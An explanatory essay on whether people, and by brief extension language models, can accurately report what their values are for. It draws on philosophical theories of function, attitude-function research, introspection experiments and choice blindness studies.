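# Unreliable introspection as a barrier to identifying what a value is for

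## What does it mean to say that a value is for something?

A value is a lasting standard or preference, such as thrift, honesty or loyalty, that guides many choices. Sometimes two of a person's values conflict. One response is pruning, which means discarding or suppressing one of the values. Another is to find out what each value is for, meaning what it does for the person, and look for a course of action that serves both purposes. The obvious way to find out is to ask the person. Sometimes their answer is accurate, and sometimes they have made it up without realising. The same doubt applies to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which show preferences and explain them when asked.

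Consider a woman who is both thrifty and generous. She buys second-hand, mends what she can and dislikes any bill she could have avoided. She also likes to help people. When a friend loses a job and falls behind on the rent, she wants both to send money and to keep it.

The content of a value is what it favours, which for her thrift means spending little and wasting nothing. Its weight is how much it counts in a choice, which shows in how large a gift she will make before she holds back. Its function, or what it is for, is the need it meets or the effect that explains why she acquired or keeps it. Her thrift might protect her from poverty, or it might keep her close to a frugal family who see lavish gifts as showing off. Its content and weight could be the same in both cases. A friend who watched her shop for a year could describe her thrift in detail and still not know which function it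 served.

### Two senses of function

Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about the word "function", and two of their definitions bear on values. One is Larry Wright's historical definition. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) explains that, for Wright, Z is the function of X when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. This definition separates functions from lucky benefits. For example, the woman's thrift leaves her with few possessions, which makes it easy for her to move house. But this ease did not help make her thrifty or keep her thrifty, so on Wright's definition it is not what her thrift is for.

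The formula also covers cases that few people would call functions. Suppose a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one, and the current would carry the small rock away if it did not. The small rock is then there because it supports the larger one, but few people would say that supporting it is the small rock's function. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, avoids such cases by defining an item's "proper function" by its history. Roughly, an item has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did the job, and it exists because they did it. An item also qualifies if it comes from a device that has the job and normally does it by producing such items. Millikan applies the account to learned behaviours, customs and words as well as organs.

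Millikan accepts the strange consequence that if molecules accidentally formed an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump blood but have no function, because it would have no history. A more useful consequence is that a thing can have a function it cannot perform. A defective can opener is still for opening cans. In the same way, thrift that developed as a protection against poverty would still be for protection even if inflation were eroding the value of the cash under the mattress.

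The ancestry requirement is a doubtful fit for values. Godfrey-Smith considers cases in which an individual, through learning, comes to use an inner state because of what that state does. He argues that these cases fit Wright's simple formula, but it is hard to see the state as one in a line of copies. The same seems true of a value that one woman acquired in her own lifetime, so Wright's formula probably suits her thrift better.

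The other definition leaves history out. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, attacked the assumption that naming a thing's function explains why the thing is there. He imagined a stone that fell from a ruined building and lodged in a mosaic of the zodiac. Local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. The stone's function is to show the time, but nobody put it there for that purpose, and its function does not explain why it is there.

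On Cummins's view, a function explains how a larger system manages to do something. Suppose a system has a complex capacity, and one of its parts, *x*, can do something simpler, *φ*. Then *φ* is the function of *x*, relative to a given analysis of that capacity, if the analysis is adequate and relies partly on *x*'s ability to do *φ*. The heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system moves food, oxygen and waste around the body. An assembly-line worker's function is whatever he does that helps explain the line's capacity to make its product, and he may have several functions if the line makes several products.

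Cummins defines a function relative to a capacity, so the function of the woman's thrift depends on which of her capacities we consider. Thrift contributes to her capacity to get through a year without wages by building reserves, and to her capacity to stay on easy terms with her parents and sisters by showing that she is still one of them. It can have both functions at once, and neither explains how she came to be thrifty.

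Philip Kitcher proposed "design" as the single notion behind both definitions, with natural selection and human intention as its two sources. Godfrey-Smith disagrees, because explaining why a part exists and explaining how a whole works are different scientific projects, even when they yield the same answer. He also distinguishes what first established a trait from what has maintained it recently, and he ties function to recent maintenance. There are then three separate things to find out about a value. The woman may have learned thrift in a poor childhood, kept it up because her mother praised it, and now depend on it mainly because her job is insecure. Her childhood matters least for settling a conflict, since she has little to lose today from neglecting an end that her thrift served only then.

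### One attitude, several possible functions

Psychologists asked a similar question: what do people gain from their attitudes, or favourable and unfavourable evaluations of things? M. Brewster Smith, Jerome Bruner and Robert White published one answer in *Opinions and Personality* (1956), after interviewing ten men at length about the Soviet Union. In *Opinions, Personality, and Political Behavior*, Smith presented the framework to political scientists as a limited and "distinctly psychological" view of their subject. Daniel Katz, who started from psychoanalysis and behaviourism, published another answer in 1960. His aim was practical, since a persuader who knows what an attitude does for someone can choose arguments that address it.

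The two lists overlap, and *Functional Attitude Theory* (Carpenter, Boster and Andrews, 2013) reports that most theorists recognise five functions. It illustrates all five with reasons for liking a make of car.

| Function | What the attitude does for the person | Why someone might like a BMW |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sorts things that bring pleasure from things that bring pain | It is sturdy and saves money on repairs |
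| Social-adjustive | Eases relations with people whose company or approval the person wants | He thinks it will impress women |
| Value-expressive | Lets the person voice principles and stay consistent with them | She is an environmentalist and approves of the maker's green technology |
| Ego-defensive | Keeps an unpleasant truth about oneself or the world out of view | He cannot get promoted, and the car makes him feel important |
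| Knowledge | Helps the person make sense of a complicated world | She takes an interest in the car industry |

The theory's central claim is that people with the same attitude may hold it for different reasons. Herek (1986), in *The Instrumentality of Attitudes*, illustrates this with two invented neighbours, Ms. Wagner and Mr. Adams, who both oppose a local home for former psychiatric patients. Ms. Wagner was recently mugged, expects the residents to be violent, and fears for her family and the price of her house. Mr. Adams badly wants his neighbours to like him, and they oppose the home. Evidence that very few former patients are violent might change her mind, but probably not his. He would need to learn that the neighbours disagree among themselves, or that they would still like him if he supported the home. Herek then has both characters oppose a home for people with AIDS, but for new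 reasons. Her opposition expresses her religious convictions, and his protects him from anxiety about his own sexuality. So we shouldn't assume that all of a person's attitudes serve the same function.

Ms. Wagner and Mr. Adams illustrate what the theory means, but they cannot show that it is true. For a long time, psychologists had little beyond such illustrations. In the opening chapter of Pratkanis, Breckler and Greenwald (1989), *Attitude Structure and Function*, Greenwald judged that claims about attitude functions were still largely unsubstantiated because the theories had prompted little research. Katz, in his foreword to the same book, conceded that the early work had lacked a rigorous method. Psychologists have since built questionnaires to measure functions, and these questionnaires rely mostly on people's own statements.

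Explaining what an attitude is for also differs from explaining what a value is for. Two of the five functions fit the thrift example well enough: protection from poverty is utilitarian, and closeness to a frugal family is social-adjustive. But a value-expressive explanation only traces an attitude to a value. If someone dislikes expensive weddings because she values thrift, we still don't know what the thrift is for. Herek suggested that the functional approach would probably extend to ideologies, which he described as systems of attitudes, beliefs and values. Extending it to single values is a reasonable further step, but the research on attitudes does not establish that the approach applies to them.

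### When a means outlives its end

An older distinction in philosophy separates instrumental values, which a person prizes for what they lead to, from terminal or intrinsic values, which she prizes for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* gives the extreme case of the monist utilitarian, for whom friendship and knowledge matter only as far as they contribute to a single foundational value. Most people's values are less neatly organized. Greenberg's *Value traps and how to avoid them* treats intrinsic values as a subset of the things a person values.

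Terminal values, which a person holds for their own sake, can have functions just as instrumental values can. A value's function is what it does and why the person has it. For example, a man may value loyalty for its own sake and be loyal because loyalty helped him keep his friends years ago. If he says that he values loyalty for itself, he is telling the truth about how he holds the value, but he hasn't explained its function.

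A value held as a means can also become an end. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives normally develop this way. A miser who learned thrift in dire need may hoard even more keenly after the need has passed. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even though his income and other people's praise no longer depend on good work. A former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea after becoming a rich banker. Allport called this change functional autonomy, and wrote that whatever bond remains between the motive and its origin is "historical, not functional".

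Allport backed the everyday examples with experiments, many of them on animals. In one, Olson set off bouts of cleaning in rats by putting collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on their ears. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning very often, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. That is decent evidence that a habit can outlast its cause, but a rat's habit is very different from a person's value, and the miser and the sailor are only plausible stories about types of people. Even if the original need has gone, something else may now sustain the motive. The banker's love of the sea, for example, may have become part of how he thinks of himself, which is a present role in Cummins's sense. Allport's argument is strongest as a warning against inferring a value's present function from its origin.

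So the question "what is this value for?" may have two correct answers. Thrift could protect both the woman's savings and her place in the family. Herek calls an attitude "complex" when it has more than one kind of benefit. The question may also have no answer. Carpenter and colleagues mention a study by Locander and Spivey, who tried to measure Katz's functions and found people whose attitudes to some objects served none of them. Herek allows for such "nonfunctional" attitudes but expects people to hold them weakly and give them up easily. Allport's miser, however, no longer needs to be thrifty but still clings to thrift. A person who finds no further end behind a value therefore cannot conclude that dropping it would be painless.

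### Why function matters in a conflict

If the woman's thrift protects her from poverty, she can work out what a year without wages would cost, set that sum aside, and give freely from the rest. She can then give her friend the rent money and still be protected from poverty.

If thrift is what keeps her close to her family, the reserve fund solves nothing. She could have three years' wages in the bank and still dread her sister's remark about the size of the gift. Giving in a way her family would think sensible might help, such as spending a weekend mending the friend's kitchen, offering a spare bed for a month, or starting a collection her parents also give to. But this would do little for a woman who lies awake worrying about her savings.

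If she trained herself out of thrift, she would lose whichever good it had been securing, and she might not learn which until she lost her job or noticed that phone calls with her family were getting shorter. She could also lose her thrift without meaning to. *Broad picture of human values*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes a mind as a set of competing preferences and suggests that a preference fades if it loses too often. If so, overruling her thrift every time a friend is short of money would be enough.

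Knowing what each value is for does not guarantee that she can resolve the conflict. Her savings may be too small to cover both the reserve and the rent, and then she has to give up some of one for the other, though she knows what she is trading. If her thrift has become autonomous, it has no further end that she could serve by other means, so she can only leave it some room beside generosity. One contributor to the online discussion *Could you explain how we can resolve conflicts between two terminal values* suggested that contingent details of how a mind works decide such cases, rather than a higher value, much as parliamentary procedure and voting systems shape what a government does. Some functions also do not deserve protection. If her thrift mostly lets her feel superior to a spendthrift brother, pruning it may be right after all.

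### Terms for judging a person's own account

The woman could say what her thrift is for. Her answer would be a self-report, which is anything a person or a model says about their own states, dispositions or reasons, however they arrived at it. Some self-reports come from introspection, which is learning about one's own mental states by a route that outside observers lack. If she works out that she is thrifty by reading her bank statements, she isn't introspecting, because her accountant could do the same.

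Confabulation is giving an explanation of oneself that one believes, unlike a lie, but that is not based on the real causes. Suppose a woman says that she saves for a rainy day, and says it because she has heard all her life that this is what saving is for. She is confabulating even if the explanation happens to be correct.

A self-report is faithful if it agrees with what drives the behaviour, so her remark about the rainy day is faithful if fear of poverty drives her saving. For a report to be grounded, the state it describes must also cause it, so that a change in the state would change the report. Her remark is not grounded, because she would repeat the proverb just as readily if she were saving to please her family. A language model could give the same explanation of a thrifty preference because its training text often mentions saving for a rainy day.

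## How accurately do people report what moved them in a particular choice?

Psychologists have mostly tested self-reports on single choices rather than on long-held values. Single choices are easier to study because an experimenter can change one thing about the situation, see whether people choose differently, and compare the result with what they say moved them. The best-known of these experiments suggested that people know very little about why they choose as they do. More recent ones, which looked at how much weight people give to things they can plainly see, found that many people know a lot.

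### Plausible reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test presented to shoppers as a consumer survey. They looked at four pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and explained why. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None of the 52 shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all of them denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position had this effect, but they guessed that people looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen every pair.

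People also reported being influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. In another experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how strongly the extract affected readers, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who had read the shorter version then saw the missing lines and predicted almost exactly the effect the others had wrongly reported.

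To explain this agreement, Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people account for a response by judging what would plausibly cause one like it, rather than by remembering how it came about. Their judgments rely on theories that they mostly share with the people around them. A man who is asked why he enjoyed a party may really be explaining why people enjoy parties. He says that he liked the guests, after quickly checking that nobody he strongly disliked was there. His answer may well be right, because many shared theories are true. But it is not grounded, since he would have said the same if he had enjoyed the party for some other reason.

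If this is how people explain themselves, they should have no privileged access to their reasons. Privileged access is an agent's advantage over an observer who has seen the same behaviour. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested for a similar advantage, using observers who had only a summary of the situation. They gave women a long job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre, and varied five details:

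- whether it described her as attractive
- whether she had superb academic credentials
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her

The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and then said how each detail had affected each rating. The observers, who never saw the application, said how details like these would affect their opinion of someone.

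On intelligence, the readers' average reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects of the details, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The observers' correlation was 0.98. On liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. The two groups' answers were similar on all four ratings, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same theories, which are accurate about what makes a person seem intelligent but not about what makes us like her.

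### How much of this survives criticism

Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about which influences would matter were no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look foolish. The influence under test may also have been only one of several causes, so someone who gave a different reason was partly right. For example, if the last pair of stockings felt softer to a shopper only because she felt it last, she could correctly say that she chose it because it felt softer, but she still wouldn't know why it did.

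In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that the original article never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that it stated its thesis in a way that no evidence could refute. They also argued that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-application experiment, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes.

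The original correlations call for caution even without a reanalysis. Each one compares averages for only five details, so one unusual detail could change it a great deal. Averages also hide individual differences. If the spilled coffee put off some readers and not others, we can't tell from the averages whether those readers were the ones who reported that it did.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, attributed the inaccurate reports to the questions people were asked. In their model, people can report what they were paying attention to while it is still in short-term memory. After that, they may have to search long-term memory, which is slow and unreliable, and if they never paid attention to something, they can only infer it. Many of the questions in the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed called for an inference. In one, an interviewer told people that they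 had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why, but they had no memory of comparing themselves with the average. A student who read only one version of the Updike extract likewise has no memory of the difference the crib made.

Ericsson and Simon also pointed to experiments with better questions. In a study by Schwartz, people sorted cards and explained each placement, and the explanation fitted the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. In an older experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most of them soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint afterwards, which Nisbett and Wilson counted as evidence against self-knowledge. But Ericsson and Simon noted that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step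 did mention the hint. Those who left it out described the idea as arriving all at once, and may have had no intermediate step to remember.

I think these objections defeat the general claim that people have little or no access to why they choose.

They apply less to the shoppers, who explained their choices right after making them and so had little time to forget. The four pairs were also identical, so we can tell without comparing groups that knit or sheerness could not have set one apart. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stocking case, defends introspection differently, arguing that its proper target is the process of deciding and not the causes of that process. That may be a fair point about introspection, but someone who wants to know what a value is for is asking about causes.

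Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the comparison with observers is confounded, and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenter expected. Participants and observers can also reach the same answer in different ways. A reader might notice that the applicant's credentials impressed her, while an observer guesses that they would. A difference between the groups is more informative, because if people describe their own choices more accurately than observers who have seen those choices, shared theories cannot fully explain their reports.

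### A hundred choices between homes or films

By 1977 there was some evidence that people could say how much different factors counted in their judgments. Most of it was about clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, and Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these experts were reciting rules from their training. They wanted researchers to check whether a stockbroker's account of his own judgments was any better than his account of a neighbouring stockbroker's, or than what he would have said before he started.

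Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a much larger test with ordinary people. Their five studies included 1,144 Americans, 723 of them choosers and 421 observers. Each chooser saw 100 pairs of options in a table that listed nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, which differed in things like plot, dialogue and cinematography, and choosers had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. The researchers told choosers to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later.

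Afterwards, the choosers rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from not at all to "It completely determined my choices". They also said which direction they preferred, such as more traffic or less.

The researchers then worked out each person's weights from the choices alone. In the standard model, a person gives home A a total value of

*V*(A) = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₉*a*₉

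where each *a* is the home's score on an attribute and each *w* is the weight of that attribute, and picks the home with the higher total. Suppose that size has a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality has 0.20, and nothing else counts. A home that scores 0.8 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen totals 0.62. It beats a home that scores 0.4 and 0.9, which totals 0.48. A computer can run this backwards and find the weights that best predict a person's 100 choices.

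Many people don't do all this arithmetic, so Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts. A person may look at a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she cares about, or note only which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. The possible combinations made six methods of choosing. Only 40% of people used the full calculation. Earlier studies had assumed that everybody did, so they probably misjudged how well people knew their own weights.

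For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine weights she reported and the nine that best fitted her choices. The table gives the average correlations.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of choosers | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
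| Observers' correlation | about 0.63 | no observers | about 0.32 |
| Choosers who reported the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, and they could score almost perfectly just by naming it. The third row excludes these people, which lowers the averages only a little. People's accuracy also went beyond knowing which attributes they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues looked only at each person's three most important attributes, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films.

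People knew less about their method than about their weights. They named the right method two to three times as often as random guessing would (one time in six, or about 17%), but more than half of them were wrong in every study. A person can apparently know that size mattered most to her without knowing whether she weighed it against other features or considered only size.

### What the observers missed

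For two of these studies, Morris and colleagues paired each observer with one chooser. The observer saw all of that person's choices, tried to report the weights and method behind them, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The choosers had no bonus, but their reported weights were closer to the fitted ones, by 0.17 on average for homes and 0.25 for films. For homes, the choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the right method.

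This is a harder test of privileged access than the job-application experiment, in which the observers knew nothing about any particular reader. Here the observers had 100 examples of one person's choices, which let them do much better than chance, but the choosers still knew something more.

It is less certain that the choosers knew this by introspection. A woman who has always hated small homes could report a heavy weight on size without having noticed anything about the choices she had just made. Morris and colleagues think such self-knowledge is unlikely to explain the choosers' whole advantage over observers. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to their chooser did no better than other observers. But nobody asked the choosers for their weights before they began, one of the checks Nisbett and Wilson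 had wanted. If the woman was relying on an old opinion of herself, her report would still be accurate and better than an observer's, but it would not be evidence of introspection.

Specialists underestimated how accurately people report their weights. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation for weights. Their mean prediction was 0.44, but the actual figures were 0.80 and 0.86. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. The senior academics were furthest off, with a mean of 0.32. The experts were almost exactly right about the method of choosing, predicting that 36% of people would report it correctly.

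Individual accuracy varied widely around these averages, from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers tried to predict who would do well using tests of attention and reasoning, as well as questionnaires on how insightful people thought they were, but none of these measures was a reliable predictor. Someone who feels she understands her own choices may therefore be no better at describing them than someone who doesn't.

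### Why the two sets of results differ

The two sets of experiments asked about different kinds of influence. Home size was in the table, it is an obvious reason to prefer a home, and the researchers included it in the list of possible answers. People looking at stockings had no reason to suspect that position mattered. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real influence is plausible, easy to notice, and has few plausible competitors. They also accepted that people know their own evaluations and plans better than observers do, and the weight someone gives to home size is close to an evaluation.

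However, their theory doesn't account for everything Morris and colleagues found. The choosers could say which of the nine attributes had counted for them in particular. A shared theory about what people want in a home doesn't explain this, because all nine were plausible reasons and the theory would give every chooser much the same weights. The job-application experiment could not have detected such individual knowledge, because it averaged over all the readers.

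The timing also helped the choosers report accurately. They had just made 100 similar choices, with instructions to notice how they were choosing and a mandatory seven-second wait before each choice to give them time to do so. Most decisions in life offer less practice and have no table of attributes. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of less explicit influences, and that in social choices they may not want to know about their own biases or admit them.

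*Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025) examined less obvious influences. In the study, 727 people completed tasks that each induced one of 11 well-known biases, such as anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their estimate towards it. Participants then reported whether and how each bias had affected them. Their reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.3 to 0.45, and many individuals were almost perfectly accurate. So people have some awareness of even these influences, though their reports were on average much less accurate than reports about the attributes of a home. The questions also drew participants' attention to each bias, a prompt that shoppers choosing between stockings don't get.

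Further experiments could separate introspection from good guessing. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues to change how participants weigh attributes, in ways the participants could not predict, and checking whether they report the change. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests training people to attend to their own mental processes. People tend to like familiar things more, but typically don't report this influence. If they began to report it after training, that would suggest attention can bring it into awareness.

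None of these experiments measured the function of a value. If the thrifty woman made 100 choices between coats, the fitted weights might confirm her report that price mattered most, but they would be the same whatever function her thrift served. Nisbett and Wilson did ask about causes, but those causes were passing features of a situation, such as where a pair of stockings lay on a table, rather than what sustains a value for years.

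## Can people say why they hold their values?

Someone who has just chosen between 100 pairs of homes can think back over her choices, but a woman asked why she is thrifty has no such series of decisions to recall. She may have been thrifty for thirty years because of something that happened when she was six. Researchers who study lasting values mostly test whether people can readily give reasons for their values and moral opinions, and whether those reasons could be why they came to hold them.

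### Values that nobody has to defend

Few people have to argue that honesty or equality is good, because nearly everyone around them already agrees. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that values are cultural truisms, or widely shared beliefs that people seldom question. Someone can hold a truism firmly and still have few arguments for it. Most of us, for example, would struggle to say why we should brush our teeth twice a day rather than once.

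To test this, Maio and Olson had people analyse their reasons for particular values and checked whether their ratings of those values changed. The method comes from research on feelings. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) had argued that thinking about the reasons for a feeling can disrupt it. People who don't know why they feel as they do will think of plausible reasons, and may then change the feeling to match them.

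The ratings did change, which Maio and Olson took as a sign that people lacked supporting reasons for their values. Suppose a man rates the importance of honesty at 8 out of 10. If he already has reasons for that rating, going over them should bring him back to about 8. If he has none, he must come up with some on the spot, and those may fit a 6 or a 10 better. In a second experiment, some people were given supporting reasons for their values, and the analysis no longer changed their ratings. That fits the theory, since they didn't have to improvise. But the supplied reasons may also have steadied the ratings of people who already had their own, by giving them a case to agree with.

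A third experiment found the same effect across people who differed in other ways. It also tested whether the ratings people gave their values after the analysis were worse than their earlier ones. The later ratings predicted people's related attitudes less well, but only among high self-monitors, who adjust how they present themselves to suit their company. So this is little evidence that thinking about a value usually leads people away from what they really care about.

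Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) reasoned in *The vulnerability of values to attack* that if people have few defences for a value, practice at defending it should make them noticeably harder to persuade against it. Before reading a message that attacked equality, some participants argued for equality or rebutted arguments against it. The message persuaded them less than it persuaded people who had prepared no defence. In the interview *Values with Greg Maio*, Maio said that people have a "low cognitive arsenal" for explaining their values, even though they largely agree on them.

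However, being able to argue for a value is different from knowing what it is for. The thrifty woman may be unable to explain why waste is wrong, yet know that she sleeps better with money in the bank. Another woman could speak eloquently against waste without suspecting that she is thrifty to please her mother. The experiments on truisms are therefore only indirect evidence about whether people know what their values are for. Their clearest lesson for anyone who asks people about their values is that a person who answers fluently may have thought of the answer only minutes earlier.

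### Explaining an opinion one never gave

If people make up their reasons when asked, they might be able to make up reasons for an opinion they don't hold. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* with 160 people walking through a park in Sweden. Each person rated 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible, and others rated topical issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism.

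The survey was on a clipboard, with some of its statements printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When the participant turned that page over the back of the board, the slip stuck to the board and exposed a different set of statements underneath. The ratings stayed in place, but some of the statements now had the opposite meaning. A person who had strongly agreed that e-mail surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which were reversed.

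Participants accepted just over half of the reversed answers, and 69% accepted at least one. The Lund University group that ran the study calls this failure to detect reversals "choice blindness". Participants caught reversals of general principles no more often than reversals of opinions on topical issues such as surveillance, even though general principles are closer to values. People who said they held strong moral opinions caught no more reversals than anyone else. Those who gave extreme ratings caught more, but they still missed almost a third.

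Many participants then argued for the opposite of the view they had expressed. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers and judged where each speaker stood on the scale. The raters unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued against their own position at least once. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (2018), a philosophy article, quotes two people who had agreed that harming the innocent can be permissible. When shown the reversed answer, one explained, "No, no one should have to get hurt." The other said that one should always find some other way.

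These explanations cannot describe how the speakers came to hold the view, because the speakers had not held it a few minutes before. It is harder to say whether people's ordinary explanations are equally ungrounded. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, suspect that confabulation is common in everyday life, because explanations of switched and unswitched answers show no difference in meaning or emotion. But a true account and an invented one can use the same words. Many people also see merit in both sides of a question like surveillance. A man who cares about both privacy and terrorism may rate the statement with privacy in mind and then, when shown the opposite rating, speak sincerely about terrorism. He has misremembered his rating, but he may really weigh the consideration he mentions.

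The philosophy article also notes that the speakers answered with arguments for their views, and that nobody replied that her parents had drummed the view into her. The article's explanation is that people feel obliged to give their reasons for holding an attitude, and make up reasons when they have none available. They seem to do so even without an audience, since participants in earlier experiments wrote down invented reasons after hearing that no one would read them. Someone who asks the thrifty woman *why* she is thrifty may well get a defence of thrift instead of its function.

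### Opinions that stay changed

For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked voters in the last weeks of the 2010 Swedish election campaign about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 participants, an experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the first, altering about seven answers per person on average. When participants had to explain the altered answers, they corrected only 22% of them. The experimenter then added up the sheet, and 92% of participants accepted as their own a total that contradicted their original position.

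The voters' intentions also moved towards the false result, by an average of 16 mm on a 100 mm line, compared with under 2 mm in a group with unaltered answers. Hall and colleagues reported that 48% of the voters were willing to consider changing sides. That figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, 6% who went from undecided to decided, and 10% who switched from one firm intention to the other.

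A later Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), found no such movement. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues repeated the trick on 56 people in Buenos Aires shortly before a presidential election. Participants missed 60% of the altered answers, but nobody who had named a candidate switched to the other. Some said afterwards that they felt too strongly about the other party to switch, and others said the questions had not covered what they cared about. In an online version with about 3,100 people, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

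A voter can lose track of several opinions and still know which side he is on. There is a hint of this in the Swedish study, where about half of the voters who resisted the false total cited their ideology or their voting history. Values may be more like this allegiance than like the separate opinions, since people often see their values as part of who they are. None of these experiments tested whether an honest person could be persuaded that she had rated honesty as worthless.

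Strandberg and colleagues tested how long the changes last. In their first experiment, 140 students marked their agreement with policy statements on a tablet, and the software moved two of the answers to the other side of the scale. The students then went over these answers with an experimenter. Half only had to read them out, while the other half also had to explain them. The students corrected 48% of the switched answers. They all rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again about a week later.

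When students had accepted a switched answer, 73% of their new ratings were on the false side of the scale a few minutes later, and 41% were there after a week. For answers the software had left alone, the figures were 11% and 12%. This comparison overstates the effect, because students tended to accept the switch on opinions they were less sure of, and such opinions may drift anyway. It is fairer to include all the switched answers, whether or not students corrected them, because the software picked them at random. On a 100 mm scale, these moved about 13 mm further from the original opinion than the untouched answers did, and the gap shrank to about 5 mm a week later, so the effect was lasting but modest.

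Students who had accepted a switched answer and argued for it moved about 10 mm further than those who had accepted one and only read it out. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result. Explaining an attitude can therefore change it, and Maio and Olson's participants also changed their ratings after listing reasons. If someone asks the thrifty woman what her thrift is for, and she settles on security because it sounds sensible, she may begin to care more about security. She would then give the same answer if asked again next month, but that would not be evidence that her first answer was right.

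### Noticing without saying so

Perhaps many of these people noticed the switch and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility with simpler choices in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people each completed 30 trials in which they picked the more beautiful of two colour photographs. In eight of these trials, the computer then showed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They objected 56% of the time, a typical rate for computerised studies.

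After the experiment, participants looked at all the pairs and tried to pick out the ones that had been switched. They identified 83% of the switches they had not objected to earlier, and seldom picked a pair that had not been switched. Their pupils had also widened more at the switched photographs than at the ones they had chosen, whether or not they objected, and people's pupils tend to widen when something surprises them. Ten participants never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key.

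In the second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces, the usual material in this research. They later identified only 29% of the switches they had not reported. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, which may explain why earlier studies with faces found so much choice blindness. Grassi and colleagues estimate that across both experiments people had noticed about two-thirds of the switches they did not report. The estimate is uncertain because the two experiments gave very different rates, and because someone who recognises a switch afterwards may be working it out rather than remembering it.

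The finding undermines the assumption that everyone who fails to object in a choice blindness study has been fooled. Grassi and colleagues see no reason why it should apply only to computer tasks, and a participant in a park may be even more reluctant to contradict the experimenter standing next to her. The moral survey partly guarded against this reluctance. In the interview afterwards, experimenters asked increasingly direct questions about whether anything had seemed wrong, and finally revealed the trick. Participants then claimed to have noticed about one in ten of the reversals of general principles, and almost none of those on topical issues. Politeness also doesn't easily explain why students in the Strandberg experiments still gave altered opinions on a paper form a week later.

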